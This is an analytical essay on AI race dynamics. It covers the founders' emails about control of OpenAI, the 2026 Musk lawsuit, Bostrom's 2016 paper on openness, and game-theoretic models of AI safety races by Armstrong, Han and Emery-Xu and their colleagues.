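By December, within a year of OpenAI's launch, Musk had begun to doubt the non-profit form he and Altman had chosen. He wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up, and that making it a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

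### Control and the "AGI dictatorship"

In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote in July that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", partly through custom chips that would put it nearly level with Google or even ahead. He wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI would have a real chance of setting the conditions under which AGI was created. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's argument to Levy that there should be many AIs. Later that month Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to for-profit company and eventually to a government project. The founders were already considering rivalry between states in their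 plans when governance researchers were beginning to study it.

Musk wanted a majority of the shares in the for-profit company and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. In late August, Brockman and Sutskever had told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that no single person could have absolute control of AGI and that this was not negotiable.

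They set out their fears in a joint email on 20 September. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Like Musk, they worried that Hassabis could create one, so they saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. The exchange is on OpenAI's page and was an exhibit at the trial. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's testimony that when his co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children.

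The founders had set up OpenAI partly so that nobody would have sole control of AGI, but they nearly gave that control to one of themselves to keep up with Google. Brockman and Sutskever admitted they had been careless about this, partly because thinking seriously about success had seemed hubristic. A rule agreed between laboratories would not have helped much, because the dispute was about how one laboratory was governed internally.

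Brockman made the plainest statement about racing in January 2018, after Musk had warned that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google. He replied that it would not matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" outlook and not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire" race. In the terms of the models, he was setting enmity below its maximum, because he thought losing to Google would be bad but a disaster would be worse. He also wanted to put more effort into the control problem. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 had listed building a safety team among the year's accomplishments, so by its own account safety work was growing while its founders worried about falling behind. However, Brockman was writing to a donor he hoped to keep, and in the same email he planned to grow from 100 staff to 900 in two years.

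That month Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Karpathy thought openness would help the leader, whereas Alexander had worried that it would help a careless outsider. Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the work.

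After Musk left OpenAI's board in February, Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she called the only clearly good action she could see. Musk doubted that he could do so in any meaningful way. Zilis did not specify a method, but her message shows that the kind of thinking that worried the 2017 LessWrong reader, who feared that suspicion between laboratories would lead to sabotage, was possible.

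### What the lawsuit brought out, and what it left out

At the trial, Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel in which Google's Larry Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favors his own species, according to Fortune (2026). Musk was under oath, but he was testifying more than ten years later and in support of his own claim. Altman's email of May 2015 is better evidence that Google was a reason for founding OpenAI, because he wrote it before the legal dispute arose.

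On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The case therefore ended before jurors could consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

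The lawyers also decided which documents the public would see. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, limited each side to exhibits from the lists it had submitted and required it to publish those the court admitted by three o'clock each day. Both sides had reasons to include emails about DeepMind. OpenAI wanted to show that it could not have kept up without billions of dollars from investors, and Musk wanted to show that he had paid for a public-spirited counterweight to Google. The published emails therefore probably exaggerate how much time the founders spent on DeepMind. They also come overwhelmingly from OpenAI's side and, apart from Hassabis's one message, describe DeepMind mainly in its competitors' words, so they cannot establish that DeepMind thought it was in a race.

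The first of these emails became public in 2024, too late to influence governance researchers' choice of subjects, though they can confirm that a researcher who assumed rivalry in 2017 was right about OpenAI. Some of their contents may have spread earlier by word of mouth. Holden Karnofsky, whose grant-making organisation also supported FHI, was on OpenAI's board during the dispute over control. In September 2017 Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a non-profit. This account is third-hand and concerns OpenAI's structure more than any race, but it places a major funder of the field close to the argument at the time.

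## Bostrom's 2016 analysis of openness

Among early research on AI governance, Bostrom's paper on openness has the clearest written link to OpenAI's launch. FHI issued it as a technical report in 2016, and the journal *Global Policy* published a lightly revised version in May 2017. Bostrom described the "recently announced OpenAI initiative" as having openness built into its brand. He also quoted Musk, who had told Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group would have an AI superpower.

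Bostrom finished the report between two and eight months after OpenAI's launch. The report cites a blog post of 22 February 2016, and Krakovna was drawing on the report in August. Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work directly on the topic, so the launch probably prompted him to choose the subject, or at least to write about it then. Most of his reasoning was older. He took the paper's two organising problems from *Superintelligence*, and he had helped to write the 2013 race model that he cited on close competition.

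Bostrom thanked all three of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, for comments and discussion, but nobody from OpenAI's founding team. Hassabis was also discussing openness with Musk at around the same time, and had written to him in January 2016 that OpenAI's approach might be dangerous. The acknowledgement doesn't specify what Hassabis contributed, and Bostrom gave a good deal of space to arguments that favored OpenAI. Bostrom also thanked Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to lead FHI's governance programme. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of that programme, lists Bostrom's paper among its research. In the 2017 version, Bostrom added Brundage, who had reviewed his book, to the acknowledgements.

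### Why openness looks good in the short run

Bostrom treated openness as a matter of degree, which a laboratory can choose separately for its source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Even the most open laboratory of 2016 could have gone further, for example by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its meetings. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma later reached a similar view in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), proposing the term "open spectrum AI" because "open source AI" hides differences of degree. For most of his paper, though, Bostrom used "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing ideas freely.

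In the short run, this kind of openness spreads useful techniques at almost no cost, since one person's use of an algorithm doesn't limit anyone else's. Over several years it could also reduce research, because a firm that gives its discoveries away earns less from them. Bostrom listed reasons why firms would still do research. They need to do their own to understand other people's, and copying takes time, which gives the inventor a head start. An inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore can profit from its own deposits even if rivals copy the method. Finally, researchers build their reputations by publishing, so an open laboratory can hire better people. Sutskever had given Musk this last reason in private a few months earlier.

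Bostrom thought that greater openness by one laboratory would probably speed up AI development, especially if the laboratory shared theory rather than finished products. He was less sure about a rule that forced every developer to be open, since it could reduce everyone's reward for research. He noted that even a single philanthropist might sometimes slow progress, citing an economic model in which free inventions displace a larger amount of commercial research.

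Later evidence supports Bostrom's guess about single releases. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) combined publication records with data from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that research activity among language-model specialists rose significantly after Meta released its LLaMA model. This is evidence from only one release, and more activity does not necessarily mean faster progress.

Bostrom also expected faster AI to be good for society in the short run. He noted that 1.2 million people die on the roads each year and that self-driving vehicles might prevent many of those deaths. He thought job losses would resemble those from earlier automation, which had hurt many workers but made societies much richer. He took military uses and surveillance seriously but did not think they outweighed the benefits. He concluded that, from a near-term perspective, almost any increase in openness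 was desirable.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes an exception in which openness leaves society worse off. In the paper's economic model, a developer chooses how open to be and what licence fee to charge a business that adapts its AI for users. Openness makes adaptation easier, but it also helps a later competitor, whose AI becomes easier to adapt too. A more open developer may also charge a higher fee, which can discourage the business from adapting the developer's AI in the first place. Society is worse off if this early loss is larger than the later gain from easier adaptation of the competitor's AI. The problem can disappear if the business can carry its experience over from one AI to another.

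### Pausing, and slower but safer AI

For the long run, Bostrom considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls advanced AI uses it for the common good. He thought openness could affect both problems by speeding up AI development, making the race closer, and letting more people take part.

Bostrom gave the least weight to how openness would affect the speed of AI development. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly reduce deaths, anyone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who cares equally about future generations would worry more about extinction, and the effect of faster development on that risk is uncertain. Superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but people would have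 less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom expected safety researchers to publish most of their work anyway, so extra openness would speed up the rest of AI research more than theirs. But he doubted that a modest increase in openness would change the pace much.

Bostrom worried more that openness would make competition closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them are likely to be near the front when superintelligence is within reach. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could pause for those six months and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken. Earlier safety research would not remove this dilemma if part of the mechanism depends on the details of the finished system.

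A close race also makes it harder to accept weaker performance in return for safety. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or its developer might have to limit what it can do. A developer far ahead of the others could tolerate this for a while and use the time to find a better method or negotiate a worldwide ban on unsafe AI. In a close race, a developer that accepted weaker performance would probably fall behind.

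Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors would probably include at least one willing to go ahead without safeguards. For example, if each competitor independently has a 5% chance of being that reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is about 23% with five competitors and 92% with fifty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

Alexander had reached much the same conclusion with his story of Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but Bostrom explained more precisely what a careful developer loses. His argument depends on the lead being very valuable, because a developer that loses little by coming second can pause however close its rivals are. It also assumes that a developer with a long lead would use it for safety, though Bostrom showed only that it could. The readers who later defended OpenAI on LessWrong doubted that DeepMind would have used a long lead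 this way.

### Who would hold the power

Closer competition also has the advantage Musk had in mind. If several developers have similar AI, it is harder for any of them to keep all the benefits or impose its wishes on everyone else. Bostrom accepted this, and explained in a note why it might matter a great deal to people alive today. If advanced AI creates enormous wealth, a person may care much more about getting some share of it than about the size of that share, and so might reasonably prefer a close race even though it is more dangerous.

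However, Bostrom thought closer competition would also make a "singleton" less likely, his term for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level, which can solve global problems of cooperation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also represent everybody, so one can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton. Bostrom's main reason for wanting one was that some future technology might make attack much easier than defence. If anyone could cheaply engineer a microbe that ruined the natural environment, while protection remained very expensive, somebody would probably release one eventually, and the danger would grow with the number of independent groups that had the technology. Malo Bourgon of MIRI raised a similar concern before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he warned that openly spreading models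 able to help design new drugs, and perhaps bioweapons, could make the world unstable.

Bostrom also worried about how digital minds, whose welfare might matter morally, would fare in a divided world. Competing owners would have a reason to copy digital workers until the last copy earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. If a country passed laws to protect these workers, the work could move abroad almost immediately, since software crosses borders easily.

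Altman had told Levy that many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness, because AIs that restrain one another would not necessarily protect people. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Openness might also make AIs more alike, since laboratories could reuse the same code, and a flaw in that code could make all the AIs fail at once. Even simple programs can interact in harmful ways, as automated traders did in the stock-market flash crash of 2010.

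Bostrom tried to make a better case for Altman's view that many AIs would be safer than one. Different developers might give their AIs different goals, and the AIs might then compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under the protection of a state that enforces the law. Without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a powerful neighbour. Bostrom thought it unclear whether many AIs would be better or worse than one overall, so he gave this question less weight than the loss of the option to slow down.

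### The model in the footnote

Openness may also change which kind of developer wins. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model he called too simple to be realistic. In the model, building an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any particular idea at an average rate of *r* per year. A team of *n* researchers finds that idea within *y* years with probability 1 − e^(−*rny*). If the ideas are independent, the team's chance of finding all of them is that probability raised to the power *k*.

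Bostrom gave no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If *r* is 0.001, one person would need a thousand years on average to find a given idea. In ten years of work, a lone researcher would have a chance of 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%, of finding it, and a team of 100 would have a chance of 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

| Ideas still missing | Lone researcher's chance | Team's chance | Team's advantage |
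|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | about 63% | about 64 times |
| 2 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 40% | about 4,000 times |
| 3 | about 1 in a million | about 25% | about 256,000 times |

The advantage grows this quickly because the team is 64 times as likely to find each idea, and that factor applies once for each of the three ideas. If everyone works in secret, each group has to find all three, and the lone researcher has almost no chance. If other people publish the first two, each group needs to find only the third. The lone researcher's chance rises ten-thousandfold, to about 1%, while the team's rises from 25% to 63%. The team is still far more likely to succeed, but its advantage is now roughly in proportion to its size. It would be exactly 100 times as likely as the lone researcher to find the last idea first.

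Sharing also helps people who aren't on a team. If a hundred people work separately and secretly on all three ideas, the chance that any of them finds all three within ten years is about 1 in 10,000. If they share everything they find, the chance that they collectively have all three rises to 25%, the same as for the team of 100.

These results depend on the ideas being hard to find. If *r* is 0.1 instead of 0.001, a lone researcher has a 25% chance of finding all three in ten years. The team is almost certain to find them, but is only about four times as likely to do so as the lone researcher. Secrecy then gives a large team much less protection. The model also leaves out computing power, which Bostrom dealt with in the main text by distinguishing a world in which developers mostly lack ideas from one in which they mostly lack hardware.

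If ideas are scarce and plenty of hardware is already available, openness could let a small group add the last insight and take control, which is the outcome Musk hoped to prevent. If hardware is scarce, openly shared ideas help whoever can buy the most computers, and power after advanced AI arrives would more closely follow existing wealth and government power. Bostrom didn't know which would be the case.

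*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some evidence on language models by comparing 809 of them released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the difference in their benchmark scores came from training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), techniques shared across the field, and techniques particular to one developer. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best models' training compute grew almost 5,000-fold during the period, while shared technical progress was worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Private techniques mattered more for smaller models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

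The comparison cannot rule out a decisive insight that nobody has had yet. It also gives little weight to ideas that every developer already uses, even if extra compute would not be worth buying without them. But it suggests that hardware has recently been the main limit at the frontier. This weakens Bostrom's objection to openness, because a developer with far more computing power can publish its ideas and still have time to pause. It also weakens Musk's defence of openness, since free ideas are of limited use to people who lack the computers to apply them.

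Alexander has reconsidered his own objection for this reason. He wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he and others had opposed OpenAI's original plan because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that "could simply leak". Anyone who obtained them could have become a frontier laboratory. The essay appeared in 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. It simplifies his earlier position a little, since his 2015 essay already mentioned the need for a big enough computer.

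### What to share, and when

Bostrom's third pathway was wider participation. Openness lets outside experts help make a laboratory's systems safer, but it also lets them help make those systems more powerful. Bostrom suggested two reasons why safety might benefit more. Developers soon find out whether a system works, but can easily persuade themselves that it is safe, so an independent opinion is more useful on safety. Outsiders also have less to gain from making someone else's product more powerful, so those who help may be more interested in the public good. An exceptionally public-spirited laboratory might do better alone, but Bostrom warned that most groups would believe this about themselves whether or not it was true.

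Bostrom gave different advice for different kinds of information. He thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much about other work. He also favored openness about goals and governance, because a laboratory that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. He was less certain about publishing capabilities, which would help society prepare and might help a government decide when to take over a project. In the 2013 race model, however, teams that know one another's capabilities can end up taking more risks.

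Bostrom thought the effect of publishing code and scientific results depended on timing. If superintelligence is still far away, other people will probably know today's discoveries by the time it arrives, so publishing them now does little to make the final race closer. A laboratory could therefore start open and become closed later, as Sutskever had proposed to Musk in January 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that people who fear a monopoly want openness partly as a guarantee that a laboratory will share the benefits of AI, and a laboratory that can stop being open at any time does not provide that guarantee. He added in a note that if opening up later is easier than closing, it may be wiser to start closed.

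OpenAI did become more closed. GPT-OSS, released in 2025, was its first open language model in half a decade, and OpenAI approved the release partly because the model was behind the closed frontier, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Habibi found a similar pattern across the industry. A ten-point lead over the best open model, on a 100-point quality scale, was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance that a developer would release its model openly. Developers who share only models they have already surpassed spread useful tools and give rivals little help in catching up. But the strongest systems stay in a few hands, which is why Ben Brooks, writing in AI Frontiers, warned of "digital feudalism" and wanted open models at the frontier.

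Bostrom ended with ways to give rivals a stake in one another's success. Developers could own shares in each other's companies, start joint research ventures, promise to collaborate, or endorse the principle that advanced AI should serve the common good. In a note, he suggested that a neutral third party could monitor their progress and help settle disputes. These ideas concerned coordination rather than openness, and went further than most critics of OpenAI had gone. But Bostrom gave them only a few sentences, and did not explain how a laboratory could check whether a rival was keeping its promises.

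### Whether open models weaken the incentive to race

Bostrom asked how openness affects the distance between competitors, but it may also affect how much they are willing to spend on the next model. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, posted on LessWrong, Jessica Taylor (2024) argued that good open models probably make them less willing to spend. In Taylor's model, one company sells a closed AI to *n* identical customers, and a model that costs *x* to train is worth *f*(*x*) a day to each of them. If the best open model cost *x* and the company's model cost *y*, no customer will pay more than *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) a day for the company's model, because the open one is free. The company's revenue over *m* days is therefore *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)), which falls as the open model improves.

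Suppose a company has a million customers, and its closed model is worth $5 a day to each of them, while an open model is worth $2. The company earns the difference, $3 million a day. If the open model improves until it is worth $4, the company earns only $1 million. Upgrading the closed model to one worth $8 would add $3 million a day in both cases, since the open model's value cancels out. But if the open model reaches $6, the old closed model earns nothing and the upgraded one earns $2 million, so the upgrade adds only $2 million. Better open models therefore either reduce the incentive to train the next closed model or leave it unchanged.

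Taylor acknowledged that the model omitted prestige, competition among several closed developers, and the ways open models help people train closed ones. Commenters thought these factors could reverse the result. One imagined that the Chinese government had decided it was too far behind to compete, until its researchers learned enough from an open model that catching up seemed possible. Another described a developer who would like AI to slow down but also wants to have the best open model, so she releases a new one sooner when a competitor overtakes her.

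Taylor and Bostrom could both be right, since a good open model might both reduce the leader's revenue and help others catch up. AI would then advance more slowly, leaving more time for safety research, but the leader would have less time to pause in the final stage of development. They also made different assumptions about what a lead is worth. In Taylor's model, a company's income depends on how much better its product is. In Bostrom's analysis, the first developer of superintelligence might influence the whole future, so even a small lead at that point could be worth more than all the developer's previous sales. One of Taylor's readers thought governments might see AI this way, in which case losing commercial profit would do little to discourage them.

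The argument returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and promised to publish its weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". In 2015 people had feared the opposite, that OpenAI's openness would speed up a race. Nathan Lambert agreed with Ball in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, reasoning that free competitors reduce closed laboratories' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, which slows progress at the frontier. He welcomed both the slowdown and the wider spread of AI.

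Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, doubted that cheap substitutes discourage investment. The free operating system Linux copied many functions of Windows and macOS, yet it became the basis for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from other products around it. Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, reported that financial analysts also expected demand for computing power to keep growing after K3. Habibi's theoretical model partly supports Taylor's view. When good open models are available, only larger firms are likely to find it profitable to develop new ones, which could leave fewer competitors, though those with the most resources. None of this measures how much a particular open release changed a closed laboratory's spending.

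Bostrom mainly analysed openness about code and ideas, which help other people build AI. Releasing weights is different, because a developer can publish them without explaining how it trained the model. The recipients get a working system but not necessarily the knowledge needed to make a better one. They also need hardware, and Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) put the cost of the chips needed to run the most capable version of K3 at several million dollars. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot might gain from the release because other organisations could run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot's computers would allow.

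Even so, open weights can make competition closer. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open and closed models advanced together in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly caught up again with an updated open model soon after OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead. Alexander and Lambert both find the remaining gap reassuring because it gives people some months to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before everyone has it. Bostrom wanted a leader to have similar time for safety work. But the gap protects a closed laboratory only from open competitors. If another closed laboratory is one month behind, a laboratory six months ahead of the best open model cannot pause for six months without losing its lead.

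## Models and experiments on AI races, before and after OpenAI

In 2016, Bostrom warned that openness would make the race closer, drawing on mathematics he had helped to work out before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can finish sooner by skimping on precautions. It starts from earlier arguments that the first true AIs would be extremely powerful and might be dangerous, and it does not mention any particular company or country. Later authors often cite the paper as a work of 2016, the year it appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, but FHI released it in October 2013, more than two years before OpenAI's launch.

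### The 2013 model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

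A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions adds at most 1 to its score. That is usually too little to overtake a more capable rival if μ is 10, but if μ is 0.1, it is always enough, provided the rival keeps its own precautions.

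Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

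Since the teams know nothing that distinguishes them, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

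*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', more capable teams can be more careful. A team's safety is then *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team wins, and as long as μ is below *en* − *e* + 1, the average risk is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)).

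If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety, *s*, depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it has no reason to compete as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, the highest level of safety that keeps its rival out, up to a maximum of 1.

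### Adding a team

OpenAI's arrival corresponds to an increase in *n*. The table gives the risk of disaster for two and three teams when μ is 1.5, a value chosen for illustration.

| Whose capability teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Three teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Three teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
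| Everyone's | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

When enmity is 1, adding a third team doubles the risk if no team knows any capabilities, and raises it by a smaller amount in the other two cases. With public capabilities, the risk rises because the best two of three teams are usually closer together than two teams on their own, with an average gap of 0.375 instead of 0.5. A 2017 complaint on LessWrong made the same point without the mathematics, saying that OpenAI had made humanity less safe by giving DeepMind a rival.

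But enmity matters as much as the number of teams. In every row, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than two teams with an enmity of 1. A newcomer that halved the hostility between developers would therefore make the race safer. Brockman hoped OpenAI would be a neutral group that collaborated widely, which might have reduced hostility somewhat, but Musk's emails about DeepMind suggest the opposite. Since nobody has measured enmity on this scale, the model can support either side of the argument about OpenAI.

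In the model, a newcomer is also as likely as any other team to be the most capable, whereas OpenAI's founders thought they were behind Google. If capabilities are public, the leader only has to worry about its closest rival, so a third team that is weaker than the other two changes nothing until it catches up and becomes dangerous.

Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from about 4.7% to 3.1%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against several rivals than against one.

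### Knowing a rival's strength and having its methods

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows its own or any other team's capabilities. At an enmity of 1, it is most dangerous when every team knows all of them, because two teams that can see they are nearly level will both cut corners. At lower enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as it is in the table when *e* is 0.5.

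This result concerns what teams know about one another's strength, so it isn't an argument against OpenAI's original policy. OpenAI promised to publish methods, which can change how strong its rivals are. The effect of sharing methods depends on how much it changes the lead. Suppose capabilities are public, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.6 ahead, so its safety is 0.6. If it publishes enough for the second team to close half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.3.

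However, Armstrong and colleagues also listed sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity. If the same publications halve enmity from 1 to 0.5, the leader's safety returns to 0.6. Sharing methods makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. The same trade-off applies when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, if sharing narrows the range of those capabilities. With two teams and an enmity of 1, halving μ from 1.5 to 0.75 raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.625, and halving enmity as well brings it back to 0.25.

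Sharing, which narrows a lead in the 2013 model, can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* models competition between great powers in which the leader shares some discoveries and, in return, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology.

### Models written after the launch

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) justified building a model by saying there was "no easy access to data describing this AI race". Their introduction pointed to AI's recent superhuman performances and the ambitions of business and political leaders, but named no laboratory.

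They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more. Developers must complete a number of rounds to win a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. The probability of a setback is proportional to how often the developer ignores safety, and reaches *p* for one that always does. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

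When the prize is large and near, developers do better as a group if all of them are safe, provided *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. Unsafe developers all arrive *s* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so as a group they do worse than safe developers if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. At a speed of 1.5, the threshold for *p* is 0.33. But developers who copy their most successful peers settle on safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 0.78 at the same speed, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival instead of half.

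Between 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would be better off if all developers acted safely, but most become unsafe, and Han and colleagues thought regulation would help. Above 0.78, developers choose safety anyway. Below 0.33, the group does best when everyone ignores safety, so regulation could do harm. When the prize is distant, the income from each round matters more and safe strategies do better, although in some conditions society would benefit from more risk-taking.

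The idea that too much safety can be harmful does not appear in the 2013 model, where society gains nothing from finishing sooner. Han and colleagues also assumed that the setback would harm only the developer that took the risk, though they reported the same results when competitors shared the damage. A government that accepted both models would still need to know how likely a disaster was, and how much time cutting corners saved, before deciding whether to regulate.

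Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, questioned the 2013 result about information. The Centre for the Governance of AI posted this preliminary draft, and a revised version appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In the 2013 model the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory, which they thought unrealistic because luck plays a part in research. They replaced the guarantee with a probability. If two competitors have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that competitor 1 wins is

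*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6, and 99% if *m* is 50. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, since cutting corners is more likely to decide who wins. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6. In a less decisive race, it is safer for competitors to know where they stand, because those who are far apart relax and even those who are close gain little from cutting corners. Whether the 2013 warning about information holds therefore depends on how predictable AI research is. The 2022 draft suggested that a race would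 be more decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers were still searching for the right algorithm.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions matter too, each team can leave some of the precautions to the other. In the earlier example, where neither team knows its own or the other's capability, μ is 1.5 and enmity is 1, the calculated risk of disaster rises from 0.25 to 0.625 if the winner's and loser's precautions count equally.

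Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with historical cases. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the United States, which believed it was behind, built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The United States also sped up after the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its satellite, Sputnik. They attributed the first reaction to a large gap and private information, and the second to a small gap and public information. These cases make the argument easier to follow, but they are weak tests of it, because whoever judges whether the gap was large or small already knows how the country reacted.

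The 2022 draft cites OpenAI's withholding of the source code for its language model GPT-3 as evidence that AI research was becoming less open. The introduction to the published version omits this example and describes the competitors as states developing weapons. The change may simply reflect the journal's readership. Still, the argument did not depend on the OpenAI example, which even in the draft concerned the company's secrecy rather than its founding.

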